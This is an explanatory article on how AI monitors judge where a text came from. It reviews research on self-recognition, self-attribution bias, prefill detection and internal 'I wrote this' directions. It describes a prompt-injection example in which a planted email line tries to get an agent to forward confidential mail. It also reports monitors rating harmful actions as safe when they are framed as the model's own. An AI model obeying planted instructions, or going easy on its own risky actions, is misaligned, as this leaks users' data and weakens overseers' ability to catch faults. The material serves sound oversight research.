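# Self-recognition and provenance in AI monitoring

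## How a monitor learns where a text came from

AI agents are programs that use a language model to read email, write code and operate other software with little supervision. Companies increasingly watch them with monitors, which are models that read another model's actions or text and rate how risky or faulty they are. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors during training, testing and deployment. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that language models commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

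The monitor is often a model closely related to the agent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one frontier agent typically monitors another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and these monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside the companies.

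A monitor often needs to know a text's provenance, meaning who or what wrote it and through which channel it arrived. Forwarding a document is ordinary office work if the user asked for it, but a leak if the request came from a stranger's email. But knowing the source can also distort a monitor's verdict, if the monitor is more lenient toward work that looks like its own.

### Roles and authority

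A language model receives its instructions, a user's question and a web page as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes by continuing that sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this sequence as the model's only input, which includes even its own earlier reasoning. Developers divide the sequence by putting special markers, called role tags, around each stretch of text. The tag gives the text a role, which is its labelled source.

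Take an agent that looks after a manager's inbox, much like the one in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026).

| Role | Source of the text | How the model should treat it | In the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The company that supplies or deploys the model | Obey it, ahead of the user | A rule against sharing project details outside the company |
| User | The person who sets the task | Obey it, within the system's rules | A request to summarise the morning's emails |
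| Reasoning | The model, before it acts | Rely on it and act on its conclusions | A plan for working through the messages |
| Assistant | The model's replies and actions | Continue from it | The summary, or a command to forward a message |
| Tool | Programs the model calls, and whatever they fetch | Use it as information, never as orders | The text of the emails |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, assigns authority by role. Certain fixed rules rank highest, followed by system messages from OpenAI, then messages from developers who build on its models, then messages from users. Assistant messages, tool messages and text that a user merely quotes have no authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* keeps this principle.

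These schemes all put tool text at the bottom, but they differ in the levels above it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* has a separate level for conversation history, below the user and above tools. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), which maps the message types of several commercial interfaces onto one scale, has only three levels (tool, user and system) and no level for the model's own outputs.

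Ye and colleagues describe the assistant tag as marking text as the model's own output, to trust and continue from, and the reasoning tag as marking conclusions to act on. Text in the assistant's turn therefore influences the model even though it has no authority to instruct the model. This matters for monitoring because the action under review is often in that turn.

Now suppose one of the emails has a line asking the reader to send a confidential project email to an outside address. The manager has asked for a summary, so the agent should treat the line as information to report. If the agent forwards the confidential email, it has followed a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model obeys as if it were an instruction from a trusted one.

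### Scores, thresholds and errors

A monitor for this inbox would receive a record of the agent's actions, perhaps with the agent's instructions and reasoning, and a prompt asking how risky those actions were. It would return a score, say from 0 to 10. The developer chooses a threshold, and any score at or above it raises an alarm. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an alarm can trigger automated safeguards or human review. Real systems may chain several such steps. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes on a model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally people.

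A judge is similar to a monitor, but it scores or ranks answers for quality and doesn't have to raise an alarm. Findings about judges are relevant to monitors, but a model that prefers its own prose won't necessarily tolerate its own leaks.

A monitor makes an error when it scores a bad action below the threshold (a missed detection) or a harmless action at or above it (a false alarm). Suppose a monitor scores four leaks 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless actions 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1. With the threshold at 5, it catches three leaks, misses one and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches the last leak but also raises a second false alarm.

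AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own evaluations. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. They still treat its counts as lower bounds.

Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The usual one is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a monitor rates a random bad case as worse than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ties count as half:

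$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{bad}} = s_{\text{good}})$$

Four leaks and five harmless actions make 20 pairs. The leaks with scores of 9 and 8 each outscore all five harmless actions, the leak with a score of 6 outscores four of them, and the leak with a score of 3 outscores three. That is 17 pairs out of 20, so the AUROC is 0.85.

Suppose the leak that scored 9 was the forwarded email, and something about its presentation leads the monitor to score it 0 instead. With the threshold back at 5, the monitor now misses two of the four leaks, and the AUROC drops to 12/20, or 0.60. If the monitor is instead lenient toward every text and halves all nine original scores, every pair keeps its order and the AUROC stays at 0.85, but no score reaches 5, so the monitor flags nothing. A monitor can therefore have a good AUROC and still fail at the threshold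 its developers use.

### Who does the reviewing

A developer who wants the forwarded email checked could give the transcript to a trusted monitor. This is a model, usually a weaker one, that its developers are confident will not deliberately misreport. It can still make honest mistakes, because a weaker model may not understand what a stronger agent has done. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore want evaluators to test separately whether a monitor is trusted and whether it is capable of catching a rogue agent.

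Another option is a second copy of the agent's model in a fresh context (a new conversation containing only the material for review). The copy is as skilled as the agent and took no part in the conversation so far. But it also shares the agent's training, so whatever led the agent to mistake a line in an email for an order could lead the copy to find the forwarding reasonable.

The option that takes the least effort and compute is to ask the agent, in the same conversation, to rate what it has just done. The question is simple to add, and the system can reuse computation from earlier in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested two forms of this in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In the same-turn form, the model acts and rates its action in a single response. In the previous-turn form, it acts in one turn and a user asks for the rating in the next. They compared both with a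 fresh context in which the action appears in the user's turn.

The experiments also varied who produced the action. A test is on-policy when the model rates its own output, and off-policy when it rates something written by another model or a person. Developers often test monitors off-policy because a fixed set of examples is easy to reuse. To present such an example as the monitor's own work, testers use a prefill, meaning they place the text in the assistant's turn as if the model had written it.

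The layout of a text therefore doesn't always show where it came from. When a fresh copy of the agent's model reviews the forwarded email, the review is on-policy, even though nothing in the layout marks the action as the copy's own. A person can also invent a forwarding command and prefill it so that the layout marks it as the model's, which makes the review off-policy. A monitor that does well on the invented command may do worse on one the model wrote.

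### Style, place and outside records

A monitor could use three kinds of evidence about where a text came from: the text's style, its position in the conversation, and a mark or record made outside the model.

If a monitor receives the inbox material without labels, it can only judge the source by style. A covering note that the agent wrote for the forwarded email might show a model's habits of phrasing. The forwarding command probably would not, because it contains little more than a message number and an address. The planted line is even harder to identify, because it may read just like something the manager would write. Labels may not solve this problem. Ye and colleagues found that models infer the source of a text from how it sounds, and that when the style and the role tag disagree, models tend to follow the style.

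A text's position in the conversation should be better evidence of its source. In OpenAI's scheme, the application, not the model, sets each message's role, so the author of an email cannot make it arrive as a user message. In a fresh context, the forwarding command appears in the user's turn as text to review. In the original conversation it appears in the assistant's turn, so the monitor has strong reason to conclude that it wrote the command itself.

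But a text's position shows only which role the application gave it. OpenAI lets developers send assistant messages that the model never generated, so a message in the assistant's turn doesn't prove that the model wrote it. Users also paste in text they didn't write. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help summarizing it for colleagues. The article has a postscript with a request that the assistant search the user's email for sensitive information and forward it to a stranger. The article, the postscript and the user's own request all arrive in the user role. The recommended response is to write the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it.

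Even a text's position in the conversation can mislead a monitor about its source. Some interfaces put tool results inside a user message, and *When Context Gets Root* still counts those results as tool text. A monitor that looked only at the outer message would give a line planted in a tool result the user's authority.

Outside records avoid some of this guesswork. The software that runs the agent can log every message with the channel it came through. For the forwarded email, the log would show the agent's command and the tool result in which the outside address first appeared, which settles whether the address came from the manager or a correspondent. A watermark is a statistical pattern put into generated text so that a detector with the right key can identify it. Because the watermark stays with the text, it could help to identify the agent's covering note if the note later turned up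 somewhere else.

These records have gaps too. The log would show that the planted line came in by email, but not whether a person or a model wrote it. A log entry also helps a monitor only if the monitor receives it. If someone pastes the entry into the monitor's prompt, the model reads it as text along with everything else there and may not weigh it properly. A developer can avoid that by having ordinary software act on the log directly, for example by blocking any message to an address that first appeared in a tool result.

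### Knowing the source and judging the action

It is easy to confuse whether anyone can know the source of a text with whether a belief about the source changes the monitor's verdict. The first question includes whether a model is capable of self-recognition, the ability to tell text it generated from text by others.

A model that cannot recognise its own text can still favour it, because a cue can take the place of recognition. If the forwarding command sits in the assistant's turn, the model does not need to identify its own style. Khullar and colleagues included 200 computer-use scenarios in which the rating model had written none of the actions. Presenting those actions as its own still shifted the ratings meaningfully. They use the term self-attribution bias for a model's general tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's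 own.

Presenting an action as a model's own can drastically change how the model rates it. In a simulation involving confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, and at 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as the model's own act. In the coding tests, the effect was much weaker when another model had written the code, so some kind of recognition may well add to the effect of the cue in the conversation. A model could also recognize its own text reliably and still rate it fairly.

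Some beliefs about the source should change the monitor's verdict. The verdict should depend almost entirely on whether the manager or a stranger asked for the forwarding, but which model issued the command should make no difference to how dangerous it was. Removing every sign of provenance would therefore deprive the monitor of evidence it needs. A developer can instead move the case to a fresh context, keep the labels that show where each instruction came from, and present the forwarding command without naming the model that issued it.

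## Experiments that ask models to pick out their own text

To test self-recognition, researchers collect answers to the same requests from several models. They then show one of those models some of the answers in a new conversation and ask which ones it wrote. The model has no memory of writing them, so it can only judge from the text. In a pair test, it sees its own answer next to someone else's and has to pick its own. In a single-text test, it sees one answer and says whether it wrote it. A judge that compares two answers has much the same information as a model in a pair test. A monitor that reads one agent's transcript has nothing to compare it with, so single-text results matter more for monitoring.

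### Conflicting results in 2024

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When shown one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, GPT-4 picked out its own with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models could most easily tell their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

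The models did worse when shown one text at a time. Only GPT-4 still showed any real skill, but its average confidence that it had written a summary stayed below 0.2 for every source, including itself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 averaged above 0.7, even for summaries written by people.

Laine and colleagues set a harder task in the same year. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), models had to continue a text and then recognise their own continuation. The other text in each pair was written by a human. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed across models, but clearly above chance for some.

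Davidson, Surkov and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024). They adapted the security questions a bank might use to check a caller's identity. Ten models each wrote questions that should let them recognise their own answers later. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each tried to pick out its own answer from two, three or five candidates.

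Davidson and colleagues found that no model consistently picked out its own answers. When choosing between an answer from Claude 3 Opus and one from GPT-3.5, both models mostly chose Opus's. Opus chose its own answer about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own only about 30% of the time. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship. They concluded that the models were picking whichever answer they thought best. On some questions, some models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time, but those answers often had a giveaway such as a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

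The results disagree partly because some experiments ask a model to tell its own text from a person's, while others ask it to tell its text from another model's. The first task is much easier. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that current frontier models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. It also cites evidence that models from different labs write very similarly, which makes it much harder to identify which model wrote a text. A model that beats chance at telling its own text from a person's may only have learned what AI writing looks like.

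### Why always answering "no" scores 90%

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models could recognize their own writing among texts written only by those models. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from prompts covering creative writing, technical explanation and opinion essays. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length and said whether it had written each one.

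Each model wrote only 100 of the 1,000 texts, so a model that always answered "no" when asked whether it wrote a text would score 90% without recognising anything. Bai and colleagues therefore took 90% as their baseline. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and no model scored above 90.0% on either.

A score below 90% does not by itself prove that a model lacks self-recognition, as three imaginary models show.

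| Imaginary model | Own texts claimed (of 100) | Others' texts claimed (of 900) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Always answers "yes" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 18% |
| Recognises some of its texts | 60 | 90 | 87% | 48% |

The model in the bottom row claims 60% of its own texts and only 10% of everyone else's, so it clearly has some self-recognition, yet its accuracy is lower than that of the model that always says "no". The F1 score separates them better. It combines precision (the share of a model's claims that are right) with recall (the share of its own texts that it claims):

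$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

All ten real models had F1 scores below 30%, much closer to the 18% a model would get by labelling every text as its own than to the partial recogniser's 48%. The F1 scores therefore support Bai and colleagues' negative conclusion better than the accuracy figures do.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed a text as their own, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of them. Gemini mostly answered "no" to the short texts and "yes" to the long ones. Accuracy was lower on the longer texts, even though they contain more evidence of style.

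### Crediting the famous models

Bai and colleagues also gave each model a list of all ten candidates and asked which one had written each text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Their answers strongly favoured GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts but were named in 94.0% of answers for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones. Only five models ever named themselves on the short texts, and four on the long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, which made it right about every text it wrote, whether or not it recognised any of them.

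The models' written reasoning helps to explain this. Bai and colleagues examined the reasoning of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM, and found that they often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and associated them with good writing. In one case GPT-5 credited a text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written the text. It used "not merely" more than any other model in the collection, and Claude rarely used it.

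Some errors were unrelated to style. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name, on the mistaken grounds that OpenAI had not released such a model. A model could in principle recognize its own style well and still fail this test because it can't identify its exact name. Most models could still identify their family. When Bai and colleagues asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten always gave the right family, while GLM identified itself as Claude half the time.

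This matters for any monitor that has to work out a text's source from its style. It may simply credit competent work to a well-known model. If the monitor is a GPT or Claude model, it may credit the work to its own family.

### The same models in different test formats

By 2026, studies had found evidence for and against self-recognition, but they had used different models and tests. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models in several formats to find out how much the format mattered. The models came from seven companies and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study tested three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which brought the total to 24 configurations.

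The models wrote answers to 250 requests in four domains: summaries of how-to articles, everyday chatbot requests, questions on sensitive topics, and programming problems. St. Amand and colleagues then tested the models on either pairs of texts or single texts, which they placed either in the user's turn, as material for review, or in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written them. All the models took the tests with text in the user's turn, and 13 also took those with text in the assistant's turn.

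The scoring avoided the problem of the 90% baseline. In single-text tests, the model was told that half of the texts were its own, and the score gave equal weight to its own texts and everyone else's. A model that always answers "no" or always answers "yes" therefore gets 50%. In pair tests, the model saw each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first answer could not raise its score.

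Accuracy was typically higher, and varied more, in tests with pairs of texts than in tests with single texts. With pairs in the user's turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80% or more in every domain, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% in several domains. With single texts, most models were close to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall on pairs but eighth on single texts, and Qwen 3.0 80B fell from third to twelfth. GPT-4.1 did well in every domain in both formats.

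Showing a model two answers gives it about twice as much text and lets it compare them directly, which could explain the higher scores, but not why some models did worse than guessing. A model that picks the wrong answer much more than half the time must be able to tell the two apart, but it misidentifies which one is its own.

### How the quality heuristic works

The likely reason is the quality heuristic, a model's habit of claiming authorship of whichever text it thinks is better. Davidson and colleagues described this habit in 2024. It can make a model appear to recognise its own text, or to consistently attribute it to another author, depending on the text it is compared with.

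For example, an agent that looks after a manager's inbox might write a summary that opens with a contract deadline at noon, while a weaker model summarises the same emails and leaves the deadline out. A fresh copy of the agent's model is then shown both summaries and asked which one it wrote. It correctly claims the one with the deadline because it judges that summary to be better.

The next morning, the agent's summary leaves out a deadline that a stronger model's summary includes. The copy again picks the better summary as its own, and this time it is wrong. On both mornings it judged by quality and did not recognise its own writing.

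Suppose a researcher repeats the test on 100 mornings. If the agent writes the better summary on 80 of them, the copy scores 80% and seems to have strong self-recognition. Against a stronger rival that writes the better summary on 80 mornings, the same copy with the same rule scores 20%. A self-recognition score therefore means little unless the reader knows who the rivals were.

St. Amand and colleagues measured the heuristic in two ways, one of which used Elo scores from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. On the standard Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them. For each pair of models, the researchers subtracted the rival's score from the score of the model being tested. Models recognized their own text almost perfectly against much weaker rivals but did worse than chance against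 stronger ones.

With pairs in the user's turn, the fitted relationship was:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + 0.15 \times \frac{\text{Elo}_{\text{test-taker}} - \text{Elo}_{\text{rival}}}{100}$$

Here *a* is the test-taker's accuracy against a rival with the same Elo score. For GPT-4o, *a* is 0.56, so the fit predicts an accuracy of about 71% against a rival 100 points weaker and about 41% against one 100 points stronger. For Claude Opus 4.1, *a* is 0.72, so its predicted accuracy is above chance in both cases, at about 87% and 57%.

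The gap in Elo scores explained between 23% and 34% of the variation in accuracy (R²) across the four formats. Accuracy changed much less with the gap when models judged single texts, partly because half of every single-text score depends on the model's own texts and so doesn't change with the rival.

In the other measurement, St. Amand and colleagues compared recognition with preference by reusing almost the same prompts but asking which answer was of higher quality instead of which one the model had written. In pair tests, the models that preferred their own answers were largely the ones that identified them as their own, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the domain. For single texts, the R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75.

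The correlation is strong, but a model might claim an answer because it prefers it, or prefer an answer because it recognises it as its own. Panickssery and colleagues argued for the second explanation, which is discussed in the section on judges. The Elo evidence is weaker but easier to interpret, because Elo scores come from human votes and do not depend on a model's preference for its own style. If models pick answers from higher-rated rivals as their own, quality must be affecting their claims.

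A monitor that uses the quality heuristic will tend to identify polished work as its own and clumsy work as someone else's, regardless of who wrote it. If the monitor is also lenient toward work it believes is its own, it will tend to be lenient toward polished work, including harmful actions that are executed well.

### Recognition between equally rated models

If the quality heuristic fully explained the results, a model should do no better than chance against a rival with the same Elo score. St. Amand and colleagues used their fit to estimate each test-taker's accuracy at an Elo gap of zero, leaving out one model that had no Elo score. Most models scored above chance.

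| Test format | Closest use in review | Test-takers | Fitted above 50% | 95% interval entirely above 50% | Average fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, user's turn | A judge compares two answers | 23 | 21 | 17 | 60% |
| Single text, user's turn | A fresh copy reviews one answer | 23 | 19 | 19 | 54% |
| Pair, assistant's turn | A model compares two answers from its own conversation | 12 | 12 | 9 | 60% |
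| Single text, assistant's turn | An agent reviews what it has just written | 12 | 8 | 8 | 52% |

Accuracy differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With pairs in the user's turn, fitted accuracy was 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. With single texts, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro both fell to 51% and Opus 4.1 fell to 62%, while GPT-4.1 rose from 53% to 60%. Developers can't rely on a pair test to find out whether a monitor recognises its own text, because the models that do best with pairs may have almost no self-recognition when they see one text at a time.

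These estimates have several weaknesses. They come from a straight line fitted to all the comparisons, most of which were between models with different Elo scores. When St. Amand and colleagues kept only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other, some models still beat chance, but too little data remained for a firm conclusion. In many of the remaining pairs, both models came from the same company, and shared training could make their texts easier or harder to tell apart. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the same rivals' texts appear in many comparisons.

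Arena's Elo scores average over many kinds of requests, so two models with equal scores may still differ greatly in how well they write code. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for the length or correctness of the answers. They note that Ackerman and Panickssery had earlier found that Llama 3 8B was worse at recognising its own text when the answers were of similar length.

A deeper problem is that the model being tested may not share the Arena voters' taste. The training that shaped how a model writes probably also shaped what it considers good writing. A model could prefer its own answer to an equally rated rival's, claim it for that reason, and score above 50% without recognising it. Matching models by Elo score controls only for quality as people judge it. The result for equally rated models is therefore good evidence that something beyond general quality helps models find their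 own text, but weaker evidence that they recognise it.

A model may also attribute to itself text that it did not write. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones, but it gave similarly high probabilities for summaries by its base model (the version before training as an assistant) and for other off-policy summaries. When it wrote summaries as a pirate, it later gave only a 0.05 probability that they were its own, against 0.89 for those it wrote as a librarian. These figures are rough, with about 30 summaries for each source, but they suggest that the model was recognising the voice of a typical assistant. A test that compared its summaries only with human ones would make this look like excellent self-recognition,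 but in a company where one assistant monitors another, it could lead the monitor to take a different model's work for its own.

Models process their own text somewhat differently from other text, though their behaviour may not show it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models predict the next word with more certainty when they continue their own text. The next section discusses this effect.

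The age of the models is another reason for caution, since none of the 21 is newer than 2025. In pair tests, models with higher Elo scores recognised their own text better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.80 across the four domains, but those correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27 among equally rated pairs. Much of the apparent improvement may have come from comparing stronger models with more models that wrote worse than they did, so the higher correlations are weak grounds for expecting much better recognition from today's models.

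### Noticing inserted text in the assistant's turn

When an agent reviews its own work in the same conversation, the work is in the assistant's turn. St. Amand and colleagues found the least self-recognition in this format, even though the prompt warned the model of a 50% chance that someone had replaced its answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied the same situation in more depth in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, to find out whether models notice a prefill.

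In one experiment, researchers asked models to make harmless choices, such as tea or coffee, and kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option and later asked the model whether all the text in its turn was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged text it had written itself. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, was only between 55% and 68% because it missed most of the insertions.

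Detection depended heavily on the wording of the question. With the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. Detection also depended on the style of the inserted text. Opus 4.5 noticed insertions in pirate dialect 93% of the time, while DeepSeek V3 never did. When the text was closer to Opus 4.5's usual style, detection fell to 6% or less.

Wang and colleagues also tested records of coding work, which are closer to what a monitor reads. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to label a run as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. This resembles the quality heuristic, with success in place of good writing. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled almost every run as not its own, including most of its own successful runs. Yet it had the highest AUROC of the 14 models tested, 0.80, in a more controlled test on ordinary conversations,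 so here too a model can have a good AUROC and still give useless yes-or-no answers.

In one experiment, the testing software had added hidden formatting marks to messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited those marks as a reason for deciding that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the marks changed the detection rates substantially. Without that check, a researcher could have mistaken a software fault for self-recognition.

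Models rarely used this ability unless asked. When Wang and colleagues told models only to continue a conversation containing a replaced turn, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement. An agent that reviews its own work will therefore usually accept whatever is in its turn as its own. But a prefilled test may give misleading results if the model behaves differently toward text that seems foreign. In the preference experiments, Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual answer without reporting that anything was wrong.

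### Training models to recognise their own text

Further training, or fine-tuning, can quickly change how well a model recognizes its own text. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples of summary pairs with the correct author marked. Both models then identified their own summaries with over 90% accuracy, and training on one collection of news articles also improved accuracy on another.

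St. Amand and colleagues tested whether self-recognition learned in one format carries over to others. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B on a few hundred examples in one format, then tested them in formats not used in training. Accuracy generally rose. In pair tests with text in the user's turn, training in other formats raised Qwen's accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, Llama's by 7 and GPT-OSS's by 2. Qwen's accuracy must have started at 44% or less to rise that much, which means it initially picked other models' answers more often than its own, and part of what it learned may have been to stop relying on quality.

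Training in one domain also helped in others on average, with exceptions. Llama gained 54 points on sensitive questions and nothing on programming. Qwen gained 33 points on programming but lost 28 on sensitive questions. The experiment covered three fairly small models and the results were uneven, so it shows that recognition can transfer between tasks, but not that it reliably will.

The researchers also trained two of the models to claim another model's text. GPT-OSS 20B learned to treat Qwen's answers as its own, and this carried over to new formats as well. The training evidently taught the model which style to claim, whether or not the text was its own. When they acted as judges after either kind of training, two of the three models also tended to rank the text they had learned to claim higher than other text (see the section on judges).

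Developers may have reasons to train models to recognize their own text. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated tasks. They trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 32B and Seed-OSS 36B to pick out their own summaries from 2,000 pairs in which the other summary was by Claude. Giving GPT-4.1 this training before the harmful examples lowered its scores on all four measures of misalignment. Three other kinds of harmless training lowered the average but made at least one measure worse. On the two open models, recognition training was not always the most effective protection, but it never made misalignment substantially worse. Training with randomly assigned author labels did make it worse.

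Training models this way could therefore make them both more stable as agents and more biased as judges. Tagade and colleagues also found that the harmful training itself reduced self-recognition to about chance in all but one of the combinations of model and training data they tested. Because fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can change whether a model recognises its own text, a developer who fine-tunes a monitor needs to retest it in the format in which it will be used.

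## What happens inside a model when it takes a text for its own

The experiments so far recorded only what models answered when asked who wrote a text. To learn how a model reaches its answer, researchers can examine the numbers it computes along the way and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and updates them with information from earlier tokens. The list at the top layer sets the probabilities for the next token. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

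A concept such as "bread" usually appears as a pattern across many of these numbers, which researchers call a direction. To find one, they give the model two sets of inputs that differ mainly in one respect, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. For authorship, the calculation is:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{own}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{own}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}} \rVert}$$

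The two averages are taken over the model's own texts and over other people's, and the division scales *v* to length 1. Steering adds this direction by replacing the activations *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs. The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. If they average (5, 2) for the model's own texts and (1, 2) for everyone else's, the difference is (4, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0). Steering someone else's text with a strength of 3 adds (3, 0), which moves a token at (1, 4) to (4, 4). The first number is now close to the average for the model's own texts, and the second is unchanged. If the model then claims to have written the text, the direction must help cause such claims.

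### A direction that makes a model claim a text

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, applied this method to the version of Llama 3 8B that Meta had trained further to act as an assistant. They used 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, where the model had attributed both correctly. They calculated a direction from the activations just before the model's answers, then removed the part that only reflected a choice of answer words such as "yes" or "I".

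Adding the direction at layers 14 to 16, about halfway up the model, could make the model claim every text it saw. Subtracting the direction made it deny every text, including its own. Removing the direction from the activations altogether made the model much less likely to claim any text.

They also checked whether the direction simply represented agreement. On an unrelated yes-or-no task about recognising people's names, adding the direction at layer 16 had no effect. Subtracting it strongly enough had a modest effect, perhaps because "not mine" overlaps with other kinds of negation.

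In another test, Ackerman and Panickssery steered the model only while it read the text under review, not while it answered. This also strongly affected which texts the model identified as its own, including when it had to choose between two. The direction therefore influences how the model processes a text as well as how it answers afterwards.

Llama 3 8B evidently has an internal signal for "I wrote this", which can be high even for a text it didn't write. Placing a text in the assistant's turn might also raise this signal, but that is a guess, because these experiments changed the activations directly. The researchers built the direction for this signal by contrasting the model's texts with human ones, so it may also partly represent "this sounds like an assistant".

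### Where the signal might come from

The base version of Llama 3 8B could not recognise its own writing in single-text tests, scoring about 50% on all four collections of texts. The chat version scored between 52% and 66% against human writing. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model learned what its own answers look like during its later training. That is plausible, but a base model also has less training in answering questions of any kind, so its failure doesn't prove that it lacks the information needed to recognise its writing.

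The chat model succeeded partly by using length as a clue, since its texts were longer than the human ones in three of the four collections. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other assistants, though it could still tell them from human writing. In the collection where the human texts were longer, trimming improved its accuracy.

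The base model's judgments also depended on length, but on two collections it tended to attribute longer texts to someone else even though its own were longer. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore argue that the chat model's correct use of length may reflect real knowledge of how it writes.

A model could also judge whether it wrote a text by how predictable the text is to it. G. and Lindsey found that models predict the next word with more certainty when continuing their own text, which suggests that such a cue exists. A related measure is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the words of a text. Llama 3 8B's own texts had much lower perplexity than human texts in all four collections, but its claims of authorship barely correlated with perplexity (at most 0.16). It would usually have done better by claiming whichever text had the lower perplexity.

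### Information that the answer leaves out

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, argue that this is a general problem. In their account, a model's activations can separate its own texts from others' even when its answers do not, so it has implicit but not explicit recognition. They recorded Qwen3 8B's activations on 400 of its own texts, 400 by people and 400 by ChatGPT.

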